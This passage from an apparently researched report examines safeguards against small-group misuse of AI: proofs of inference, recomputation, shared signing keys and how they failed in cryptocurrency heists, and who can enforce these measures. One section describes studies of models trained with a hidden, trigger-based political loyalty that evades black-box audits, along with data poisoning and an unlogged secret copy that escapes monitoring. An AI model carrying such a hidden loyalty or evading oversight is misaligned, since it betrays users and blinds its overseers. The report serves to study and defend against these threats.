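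This is feasible because most of a language model's work is multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices, and checking a multiplication is much easier than doing it. Suppose a server multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and claims that the answer has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. A checker can find the error with two random numbers, say 3 and 5:

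- Multiplying each row of the second matrix by them gives 5 × 3 + 6 × 5 = 45 and 7 × 3 + 8 × 5 = 61.
- Multiplying each row of the first matrix by 45 and 61 gives 167 and 379.
- Multiplying each row of the claimed answer by 3 and 5 gives 167 and 384, so the claim is false.

For two square matrices with 5,120 rows, this check takes about 1,700 times fewer multiplications than computing the product. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate versions, in which the checker doesn't need to see the weights. For steps such as exponentials, the company proves that each input and its output appear together in a fixed table.

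The time needed to prove a model's reply has fallen quickly. In early 2025, *TOPLOC* (2025) estimated that proving a 2,000-token reply with an existing method would take about 23 days. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it had tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens per second. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

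An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to an Anthropic figure reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The table also includes a measurement of zkLLM from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), one of DeepProve from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), and Solberg's (2026) results in *Sable* for a system built at the company MoonMath.ai.

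| System | Model size (parameters) | Tokens covered | Proof time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| DeepProve, without a GPU | About 774 million | 16 | 526 seconds |
| VerInf | 400 billion | 1,000 | 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 1,024 | About 9 seconds on average, in batches |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 16,384 | 398 seconds |

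The systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things, so the times are only roughly comparable. Even so, Allen and colleagues now seem to have been too pessimistic in August 2026, when they judged frontier models to be several orders of magnitude out of reach. Anthropic and Solberg measured their own systems, but both have published their code. Attestable, a start-up, claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model but has not published its code.

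Proving an answer still takes far more computation than producing it. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to process the same text, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own software for running the model. An auditor could reduce the computation by demanding proofs for only a random sample of answers. The company would have to log every answer first, so that it couldn't change the answers after learning which ones the auditor had chosen. Proving one answer in a thousand would add less than 10% to the GPU time.

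If a company used the wrong model for 1% of its answers, 500 random checks would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If it did so for one answer in a million, the same checks would have a one in 2,000 chance. Random checks are therefore likely to catch a company that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but would probably miss a single secret use.

A company would also have to change how it runs the model. Ordinary AI software rounds numbers in ways that vary between machines, so Sable and FlashProve both generate proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with FlashProve's whole-number model, and none matched its top choice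 at every position. A mismatch is therefore evidence of cheating only if the company had promised to use the whole-number version.

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use to choose words. Sable handles longer texts and does check sampling, but its proofs leak a little information about the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the weights, so the current version of Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

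*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a check that needs much less computation. The server commits to its intermediate results in a Merkle tree, then reveals only the values along a path through the network. On the 7-billion-parameter model that took zkLLM 388 seconds, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds. However, one path covers only a tiny part of the calculation, so the check can miss a small change elsewhere.

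### Running the model again

An outsider who has the weights can repeat the calculation and compare the answers. This would work for a regulator that holds a copy, but not for the public. Rounding is a problem here too, because the order of additions affects the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A difference like this can change one token, and then all the tokens after it.

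One solution is to fix the order of every operation. Another is to accept small differences, which leaves a dishonest company some room to cheat. *TOPLOC* accepts small differences and compresses the intermediate results into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, and checking an answer was much faster than producing it.

Recomputation can also expose stolen weights leaving a data centre. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues consider a thief who hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary-looking replies. A checker that knows the random number used to choose the tokens can work out almost exactly what each reply should have been, so tokens the thief chose to carry data stand out.

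The company and the checker may disagree about the result. Allen and colleagues explain how a smart contract could settle the dispute without repeating the whole calculation:

1. The company deposits money and posts its result on the ledger.
2. For a limited time, anyone who gets a different result can post it with a deposit. Each side also commits to a record of the computer's memory after every step.
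3. The contract asks both sides for the memory halfway through. If they agree there, the error is in the second half; if they don't, it is in the first.
4. The contract keeps halving the disputed part until one step remains. It carries out that step itself and penalises the side that got it wrong.

A calculation with a million steps needs only about 20 rounds. The Arbitrum and Optimism networks use this method for ordinary transactions, but Allen and colleagues report that it has not yet been applicable to AI. Updating the commitment every time the memory changes takes too much extra work. Newer designs treat a whole matrix multiplication as one step, which is too large for a normal smart contract to check. So Verde relies on more powerful referees, and TAO uses either known limits on rounding errors or a committee that repeats the step.

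Recomputation takes at most about one extra run of the model for each answer checked, which is much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof requires. But it requires at least one honest party who has the weights and inputs and does the check. Zero-knowledge proofs don't need such a party, but they need a correct checking program and a trustworthy source for the model's fingerprint. FlashProve has a slow checking program with a formal guarantee and a fast one without that guarantee, although the two agreed in every test.

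### A copy that nobody reports

A company could use all these methods for its public service while the chief executive's staff run a second copy of the model, without restrictions or a log, elsewhere in the building. Independent witnesses would still sign the public service's log, its servers would still issue valid attestations, and the company could still prove any answer an auditor selected.

If staff ran a secret copy of the model on a second set of servers, every check would still succeed. The log would have no missing links, because staff would never have added the copy's activity to it. Those servers would not have to issue attestations, and nobody would ask for proofs of answers they didn't know about. Recomputation needs a recorded input, and the copy would leave none.

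| Method | Record unaltered? | Approved model ran? | Every use logged? | Use legitimate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log with witnesses | Yes | No | No | No, but reviewers can examine the entries |
| Attestation | No | Yes, on attested servers | Only on servers whose approved software writes the log | Only as far as the software enforces rules |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes, for the answers proved | No | No |
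| Recomputation | No | Yes, for the answers repeated | No | No |

UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* explains that laboratories would have to publish a fingerprint for every model they release. A plotter might prefer a more capable model that the company had never released or mentioned, and that model might not have a fingerprint. There are no current plans to use FlashProve in any laboratory's products.

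To find a secret copy, outsiders would have to account for how the chips are used as well as for the model's answers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that would record every pass through a model, along with the machine and time. It would compare the recorded work with what the hardware could have done, and use physical monitoring and memory wiping to stop anyone from hiding a model on supposedly idle chips. Power sensors could provide a rougher check. FAR.AI's report suggests that measurements from outside a data centre the suspect controls may resist some kinds of manipulation better than attestations from inside it.

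The accounting would have to be very precise. At four bits per parameter, a 400-billion-parameter model takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on three 80-gigabyte chips, or 0.03% of the chips in a 10,000-chip data centre. Three chips could give a plotter a private adviser, but replacing thousands of officials or soldiers would take far more computing power, which would be easier to notice. The method also covers only known data centres, and the company might run its secret copy on rented chips elsewhere.

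Even a complete record would not show whether each use was legitimate. Defenders and attackers who search software for weaknesses might both enter "security testing" as the purpose. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) aims to let users verify that a developer applied the safety filter it had announced. This would catch a developer who switched the filter off, but not misuse that the filter allows. Unlike a filter, a log lets reviewers look for patterns across months of requests that each seem harmless. But they would need to read the log's contents, which witnesses who see only hashes cannot do.

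### When the approved model has a hidden loyalty

Proofs of inference could even help a plotter who had trained a hidden loyalty into the model before it was approved. Each valid proof would reassure users that they were getting the approved weights, but those weights would contain the loyalty. Finding the loyalty requires auditing the model itself.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built test models to see how well such audits work. They trained three versions of an open model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to promote one politician's interests in a harmful way, but only in a narrow kind of conversation. The models did so in about 70% of new conversations of that kind, but at most once in 40 similar conversations without the trigger.

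Lamerton and Roger then tried five standard ways of questioning a model without looking inside it, such as asking it directly or writing the start of its answer. None found the loyalty in any model when the auditor didn't know which politician it served, even if the auditor knew what triggered the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17% across the methods and the three models. Without the name, an automated auditing program also couldn't reliably distinguish the disloyal models from normal ones.

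These were small models with one type of loyalty, and the auditors could only talk to them. Lamerton and Roger cite an earlier experiment in which researchers who examined a model's internal workings found a hidden objective. The results are evidence against relying on conversation alone and a reason for auditors to demand access to the weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026, also considers deep access necessary for a credible audit.

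Confidential computing can help auditors keep their tests secret from the company they are auditing. MINT Research describes an arrangement in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

Inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger gave another AI model random samples of 100 training conversations and asked it to rate how concerning each one was. It identified harmful examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms than at higher proportions. Much smaller amounts may be enough to corrupt a model. Earlier research they cite found that about 250 documents could plant a simple hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A random sample of 100 from a large dataset would almost certainly contain none of them, so a monitor would have to read the whole dataset.

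The auditors would also need to know that the company had shown them the real training data. Proofs of training could help with this. Lamerton and Roger created their models' loyalties with LoRA, a way to retrain a finished model with relatively little compute. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports proof times of 122 to 249 seconds for LoRA on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. For training more generally, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes up to 131 seconds to prove a 512-token piece of the training for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

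A training run on a trillion tokens contains about two billion pieces of 500 tokens each, so an auditor could check only a small sample. The sample would probably expose a company that had trained on a different dataset throughout, but not one that had slipped in 250 extra documents.

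## How have systems with shared keys fared in practice?

Audits can expose misuse, but blocking it usually depends on key holders who can refuse permission. The proposals assume that key holders are independent, understand what they are approving, and can act when needed. Nobody has tested those assumptions on a powerful AI model, but people have relied on them for years to protect the internet's naming system, nuclear weapons and billions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

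### The keys to the internet's names

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. The root zone, the file at the top of this system, lists the servers responsible for .com, .org and every other ending. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has forged the answers, and the chain of signatures starts from one private key, the root key. ICANN, a non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its IANA service.

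IANA keeps the root key inside tamper-resistant devices in two guarded buildings, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each building has its own group of seven "crypto officers", and under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), it takes three of them to activate a device. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that handles the root zone's everyday signing.

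The officers hold the keys to safe deposit boxes inside the building, and the boxes contain the smart cards that activate the devices. They can't take the root key home or use it on their own. Even if three officers conspired, they would need IANA's staff to let them in, and the staff need three officers for a normal activation. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which is printed in the public policy, so the protection comes from who has access to the cards and who is watching.

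A separate key encrypts the backups of the root key, and five of seven other outsiders must combine their shares to rebuild it. This threshold is higher than the one for normal activation, which makes sense because the root key stays inside the device during activation, whereas someone with a backup and the key to it could make a working copy. Each of the seven must prove once a year that they still have their share.

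IANA uses the root key about four times a year, at key signing ceremonies. Participants follow a published script while IANA streams the event online, and each ceremony normally produces signatures for the next three months. Small deviations from the script are common. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, said the April 2025 ceremony was the first in two years without any. The overall record is still good. IANA (2026) reports sixteen consecutive audits of the root key without a failed control, and there is no public evidence that anyone has copied the key.

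### When the officers could not travel

The worst problems so far have come from a shortage of available key holders. On 11 February 2020, the day before a key ceremony, a safe in El Segundo would not open. In *Root KSK Management in 2020*, Kim Davies (2020), the head of IANA, recalls that drilling into it took about 20 hours over two days. Meanwhile, the staff worried that the officers would have to fly home before the work was finished. The ceremony took place four days late.

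Two months later, the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. According to Domain Incite, a news site about the domain-name industry, the El Segundo officers lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States. Spreading holders across countries guards against collusion, but Davies called it "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from a pandemic. IANA considered leaving the root zone unsigned as a last resort.

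Instead, four officers sent their credentials to four staff members in the Los Angeles area. On 23 April, seven people entered the building and used the root key while the officers watched by video and could interrupt. ICANN had planned to sign nine months of material instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

The ceremony formally satisfied the 3-of-7 rule, but everyone in the building worked for ICANN or its IANA affiliate. Sergey Myasoedov had objected on a mailing list for network operators that the outside officers were the only source of confidence in the process. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, replied that anyone could watch and that an outside firm audited the process. This defence is convincing for ICANN, which had discussed the plan in public and had no obvious reason to cheat. However, the leaders of an AI company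 might declare an emergency in order to collect the outsiders' credentials.

ICANN could also use the root key without the minimum number of officers. Davies notes that the buildings are designed to let staff do this after a disaster, and that the boxes of two officers who resigned had already needed drilling open. The threshold therefore makes it hard for ICANN to use the key unnoticed, but does not physically stop it. The designers were most concerned about undetected access, because they could replace the key after a break-in they detected.

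Replacing officers and keys is slow, though. The April ceremony went ahead without the planned replacement of two officers. Replacing the root key takes years, because computers around the world store its public half and have to obtain the new one. IANA first did this in 2018. It began publishing the next key in early 2025 and switched to it on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, says ICANN completed the switch on schedule but is assessing reports that it affected some systems. An international body that needed to replace a stolen signing key in millions of AI chips might not have years to do it.

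### Two officers for one missile

The United States does not allow anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. To launch a Minuteman missile, two officers in an underground control centre check that the order is authentic, then turn their keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. Two officers in another control centre normally have to do the same before the missile launches. This protects well against one rogue or mistaken officer, and there is no public record of an unauthorised launch.

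The officers do not judge independently, however. They have the same training and receive the same order, and their job is to confirm that the order is genuine, not to decide whether it is wise. The president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

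Two-person control therefore restricts everyone in the chain of command except the person at the top, much like two-person approval inside an AI company.

### Five signatures from one company

Cryptocurrency provides many more examples of failure, because anyone who obtains enough signatures can take the money. The best-known cases are unusually large thefts, and shared wallets that work as intended rarely make the news, so these cases can be used to study how signature thresholds fail but not to estimate how often they fail.

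Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. Players could move money between Ronin and Ethereum through a bridge, which released funds when five of nine validators signed. On 23 March 2022, attackers used five valid signatures to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) puts the loss at about $600 million.

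Ronin's *Community Alert* explains how the attackers got the signatures. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so breaking into its systems gave them four signatures. The fifth came from the validator of Axie DAO, a separate organisation associated with the game. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a huge number of users, Axie DAO allowed it to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Three months later, the attackers used it to get the fifth signature through Sky Mavis.

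The attackers had to compromise five validators. Because one company ran four of the validators, they needed to breach only two organisations, and the forgotten permission reduced that to one. Although the ledger was public, Ronin did not confirm the theft until 29 March, six days after it happened (Fortune, 2022).

Sky Mavis then planned to increase the number of validators to 100. This would help only if many organisations ran them and none could sign for another.

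### Signers who approved something else

Attackers don't need to steal keys if they can deceive the people who hold them. On 21 February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion in ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. Major news reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever, according to Communications of the ACM. The security firm NCC Group explains that the ether was in a wallet that required approval from at least three signers. The signers were all Bybit employees, who reviewed and approved transactions on a website called Safe{Wallet}.

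The theft worked like this:

1. The attackers tricked a Safe{Wallet} developer and took over his computer. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* says they also stole temporary credentials for the company's cloud account.
2. They added malicious code to the website.
3. The website showed Bybit's signers what looked like a routine internal transfer. The request they were actually signing gave the attackers control of the wallet.
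4. The signers approved it, and the attackers emptied the wallet. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that the malicious code disappeared from the website two minutes later.

Bybit says outside investigators found no breach of its own systems. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation confirms that the attack came through a developer's computer and attributes it to the Lazarus Group, hackers working for North Korea. Every signature was genuine, and requiring ten signers instead of three would have been no safer if they had all trusted the same web page.

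The same trick could fool key holders who approve AI models. They might see a hash with a label such as "safety update" when the hash actually belonged to an unrestricted version. To catch this, each holder would need to separately get the model's file or a trustworthy description of it, and check the hash on their own computer with software from a different supplier.

Drift, a cryptocurrency trading service on the Solana blockchain, gave five signers on its Security Council shared control of its most important settings. On 1 April 2026, attackers took over the council's powers using approvals that two signers had been tricked into giving and that stayed valid for too long. The attackers then listed a worthless token on the exchange, turned off the withdrawal limits, and used the token as collateral to withdraw real assets. BlockSec (2026), a security firm, estimates the loss at $285.3 million.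 Fortune (2026) reports that the analytics firm Elliptic saw signs of North Korean involvement.

Approvals on Solana normally expire quickly if unused, but a feature called a durable nonce can keep them valid indefinitely. BlockSec says the attackers used phishing or misleading requests to get the two signers to approve transactions in advance, then waited for the right moment to use them. Licences for AI chips that could be saved for later use would create the same weakness.

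According to Four Pillars, a research firm, Drift moved to a new group of signers on 27 March, but within days the attackers had regained access to enough of them to meet the signing threshold. That threshold was also low, at two of five signers. If each signer independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt or deceived, there is an 8.1% chance that at least two of the five are, which is hardly better than relying on one person.

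### Reversing what the code allowed

The DAO was an early investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum. On 17 June 2016, an attacker began draining it without stealing a key or winning a vote. The contract had a "split" function that let investors move their share of the money into a new fund. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, explained that the attacker called this function again before the first call had finished, and so collected the same money many times. This worked because the contract paid out before reducing the investor's balance.

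The DAO's rules made the attacker wait several weeks before withdrawing anything from the new fund. Ethereum's users spent that time arguing about what to do. They first considered freezing the money, and after a week the developer Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, remarked on the "surprising amount of debate" this decision took. They then turned to a hard fork, an update to Ethereum's software that would move the money out of the attacker's reach. On 15 July another developer, Wilcke (2016), wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that no decision was right, and that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision.

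Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reports that 87% of votes cast in an informal poll, weighted by ether, supported the change. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) puts support among miners, the operators who added new entries to the ledger, at roughly 85%. On 20 July, the updated software moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which The DAO's investors could reclaim their money.

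Opponents said the change undermined the promise that nobody could alter the ledger. Some continued to run the old version, on which the attacker kept the money. It survives as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) committed the foundation to the new version, but called the decision difficult and said the foundation did not oppose the existence of other versions.

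The people who run a ledger can therefore override a smart contract if enough of them agree. They could use this power to undo a plotter's takeover of a DAO that governs an AI model, but a majority could also use it to remove a limit that the contract's designers had meant to be permanent. Such an override is also a poor emergency procedure. The reversal took 33 days, and Ethereum's users did not do the same for Bybit, which lost far more.

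The reversal also depended on the stolen ether existing only as entries on the ledger, where the waiting period kept it in place until the users had decided. A change to the ledger could not take back a model's decryption key once it was stolen.

### Counting keys that fail together

Apart from The DAO, where the fault was in the code, each of these systems had fewer independent safeguards than its rule suggested.

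| System | Rule on paper | What was enough in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root key, April 2020 | 3 of 7 outside officers | ICANN and IANA staff, with credentials the officers had sent them |
| Minuteman missiles | Two officers, normally in each of two control centres | One genuine order from the president |
| Ronin | 5 of 9 validators | Access to one company's systems |
| Bybit | At least 3 signers | Control of one website |
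| Drift | 2 of 5 signers | Two deceived signers and approvals that never expired |

A shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit of a threshold. In the earlier example, each holder had a 10% chance of being corrupt, and a 3-of-5 rule reduced the risk of abuse to 0.86% if the holders were independent. Suppose each holder's risk is still 10%, but about half of it now comes from a website that all five use to approve requests:

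- Attackers have a 5% chance of taking over the website, which gives them all five approvals.
- If they don't, each holder still has a separate 5.3% chance of being corrupt or deceived, so the total for each holder is still 10%. The chance that at least three of the five fail separately is about 0.13%.
- The overall risk is 5% plus 95% of 0.13%, or about 5.1%.

Compared with relying on one holder, the threshold now only halves the risk, instead of reducing it by a factor of almost twelve. If the five holders used separate websites, each with the same 5% risk, the overall risk would fall back to 0.86%.

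Having one company manage several keys can be even worse. If a company runs three of the five keys and has a 10% chance of being compromised, attackers who get into its systems need no other keys, so the overall risk is 10%, the same as with a single holder.

It would therefore be safer to judge a system by how many organisations hold its keys than by how many keys it has. An AI project could require approval from three bodies that have different employers, live under different governments and check requests with different software. Temporary permissions should expire unless someone renews them, because the Ronin and Drift attackers both used permissions that should no longer have been valid. The project also needs a quick way to replace missing key holders, and its own management must not be able to control that process. Otherwise, an emergency could put every key in the hands of one organisation.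 These precautions would make the system slower and more expensive, and the same convincing lie about a model's purpose could still deceive holders who use different software.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The root key is unusually easy to supervise. Under IANA's policy, it may sign only one kind of record, and anyone can check the published result. One ceremony covers three months. An AI service that answered 1,000 requests a second would answer almost eight billion in that time, too many for a committee to read. The key holders could approve a model or a set of rules, but software would have to apply the rules to each request. Much of the misuse could then fall within permissions the holders had already given.

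Misuse of AI may also be harder to detect than theft. Customers eventually notice that their money is gone, but nothing goes missing when a chief executive secretly asks a model for advice on seizing power.

The largest difference is that a model can be copied. The root key can stay inside its device for years, and its signatures don't help anyone reconstruct it. A company has to load a model's weights onto many machines to serve its customers, and the model's answers can help someone train an imitation. If thieves copied the root key, ICANN could replace it, and the stolen key would be useless once computers stopped trusting it. Stolen money can also be replaced, and Ronin's *Back to Building* says that users were getting all their funds back. But no later vote or new key can take away a stolen model's abilities. An AI project therefore has to prevent the first unauthorised copy, while ICANN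 can accept a design that mainly detects intruders.

There is also little evidence about how well shared keys work when an organization's own leaders try to get around them, as the leaders of an AI company might. Such leaders are the adversary who matters most in small-group misuse. Sky Mavis, Bybit and Drift wanted their safeguards to stop outside thieves, and ICANN wanted its ceremonies to earn public trust, so none of them was trying to get around its own rule.

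## Who can enforce these mechanisms, and who answers when they fail?

An AI company's leaders could decline to adopt a shared-key rule, or adopt one and repeal it later, so the rule binds them only if someone else can require them to adopt and keep it.

### Why would a developer give up sole control?

Allen and colleagues see little commercial reason for developers to share control, except perhaps pressure from regulators or a competitive advantage. They add that many AI companies have tried unusual forms of governance meant to serve the public, but that these have proved vulnerable to large stakeholders' pressure for profit, including from those who control the companies' computing power. Investors can't remove a cryptographic lock as easily as they can outvote a board, which makes the lock stronger but also gives them a reason to oppose it before it is adopted.

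Developers that adopt these mechanisms could gain a competitive advantage if customers want them. An army or a foreign government might refuse to buy a model that its supplier could secretly change, and demand a share of the key that approves updates. But it would be protecting itself, and might not care whether the public was protected too.

A legislature could act more directly by forbidding anyone to run a model above a certain capability unless several independent bodies held the keys. Every company in the country would face the same requirement, so none would fall behind a domestic competitor by complying. But the government that wrote the law could exempt itself.

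Lenders, cloud companies and chip makers could also require developers to adopt shared control as a condition of supply. They would have most of their leverage before handing over the money or chips, unless the chips needed licences that were renewed regularly. Some cloud companies have invested in the developers they supply, which gives them a reason not to slow those developers down. Because few firms make advanced AI chips, this approach would also let those firms set the terms for everyone else.

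A treaty could place key holders in several countries, out of reach of any one police force. States that fear one another's AI have a motive to sign one, but each also fears being the only one to comply. Suppose a state gains *G* if both it and its rival accept limits, and loses *L* if it alone accepts them, compared with no limits for anyone. If *p* is the chance that the rival really complies, accepting is worthwhile only if

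*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If a state would lose four times as much from restraining itself alone as it would gain from mutual restraint, it has to be more than 80% sure that its rival will comply. That threshold rises if the state could gain by cheating while its rival complies.

Attestation and inspections could raise *p*. Exchanging key shares could lower *L*, because a state that caught its rival cheating could stop the rival's model in return, although it couldn't stop a secret copy kept outside the lock. Mutual distrust therefore seems a better motive for sharing control than commercial interest, but there is no example yet of rivals doing this with AI models.

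### What else could a blocked group use?

A group that the key holders refuse can train, steal or download another model. Training a comparable one takes a great deal of computing power, although distributed training makes it less conspicuous. Downloading is easiest, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to use, and nobody can recall those copies or make them depend on signatures.

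These open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 58. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leading open-weight model in the comparison it cited. The index's top score had been 53 three weeks earlier, so a gap of about 12 points probably represents months of progress rather than years. That is a rough guess, because scores rise unevenly and the index averages many skills.

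A restriction on one model loses most of its value once an unrestricted model catches up. If open-weight models took eight months to match a new closed model, a restriction that began six months after release would be useful for only two months.

For at least one task, the gap may already be zero. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a public model, and had it find software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave this exploit task to eight other models, and all of them could do it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was defending its product, and the test covered only one flaw. The company still considers Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer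 safeguards, better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Downloadable models that catch up with restricted ones help some kinds of misuse more than others. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs a model that is good enough, so a restriction only postpones the danger until a downloadable model reaches that level. A plotter who relies on exclusive access needs a better model than everyone else has, and a downloaded model gives no such lead because the plotter's opponents can download it too. To stop this plotter, the key holders would have to lock each new model before the developer's leaders could use it, but they would not have to keep any model locked forever.

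### The order of June 2026

The Amazon researchers' findings also led the US government to cut off access to both models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the administration had never before ordered a company to restrict access to a model.

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Citing national security, the government told the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer.

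Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific reasons and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. The company complied, but it called the order a misunderstanding and argued that the same standard would halt essentially all new releases by leading developers.

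On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also flags harmless requests more often. The company promised officials computing power for their own tests and earlier access to important new models, but it did not give them a key or a formal vote.

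The episode shows that a government can block a model in its jurisdiction without holding any keys. If Fable 5 had needed signatures from five independent Americans, the order would have worked just as well, because it was addressed to the company that ran the model. Hosting the model abroad might not have prevented this either, since a US company has to obey US law wherever its machines are.

The nationality rule would also cause a problem for shared keys. Suppose any three of five key holders can authorise a model's use, and three of the five are foreign. A similar order might bar those three from taking part, leaving too few to run the model. If only two were foreign, the model could keep running, but only citizens of the country that gave the order could authorise its use.

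Forcing people to run a model is harder than forcing them to stop, because running it requires three signatures and key holders in other countries can refuse to sign, while stopping it requires only one company to comply. The June order is therefore no evidence that a government could take over a system whose keys are spread across borders. But a government could seize machines on which the model was already decrypted, or order the company to train an unlocked successor.

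A government can also press a company to loosen its rules. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could limit federal agencies' use of its products. The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reports that the label followed a dispute in which Anthropic insisted on safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

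The June order may reassure people who worry more about companies than about governments, because an outside authority stopped a powerful developer within hours. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Without such a process, access depends on private negotiation. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced a request the same summer to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

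### Who is liable for a quorum's decision?

Suppose three of five key holders approve a contractor's request for an unrestricted model, and the contractor uses it to shut down hospitals. The contractor is responsible, but the victims may also want compensation from the key holders who approved the request. The closest precedents come from lawsuits over decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs).

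The company bZeroX ran trading software on Ethereum. In August 2021 it transferred control of the software to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, which kept running it the same way. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US financial regulator, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to protect the software from regulators. In September 2022 the CFTC (2022) announced a $250,000 penalty for bZeroX and its two founders, and charged Ooki DAO as the company's successor. In its settlement order, the CFTC defines the DAO as an association of the token holders who vote to govern it.

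Ooki DAO never appeared in court, so the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the CFTC's factual claims as true. On that basis, its *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) treats the DAO as an unincorporated association that the CFTC could sue. The court's *Judgment* imposes a $643,542 penalty and a permanent injunction. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* notes that the ruling held no member personally liable, and quotes a lawyer who considered it a limited precedent because the DAO had defaulted.

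The settlement with the founders went further and held them personally liable for the DAO's violations because they were voting token holders. According to a dissenting statement published by the CFTC, the basis for this liability was only three state-law cases between private parties.

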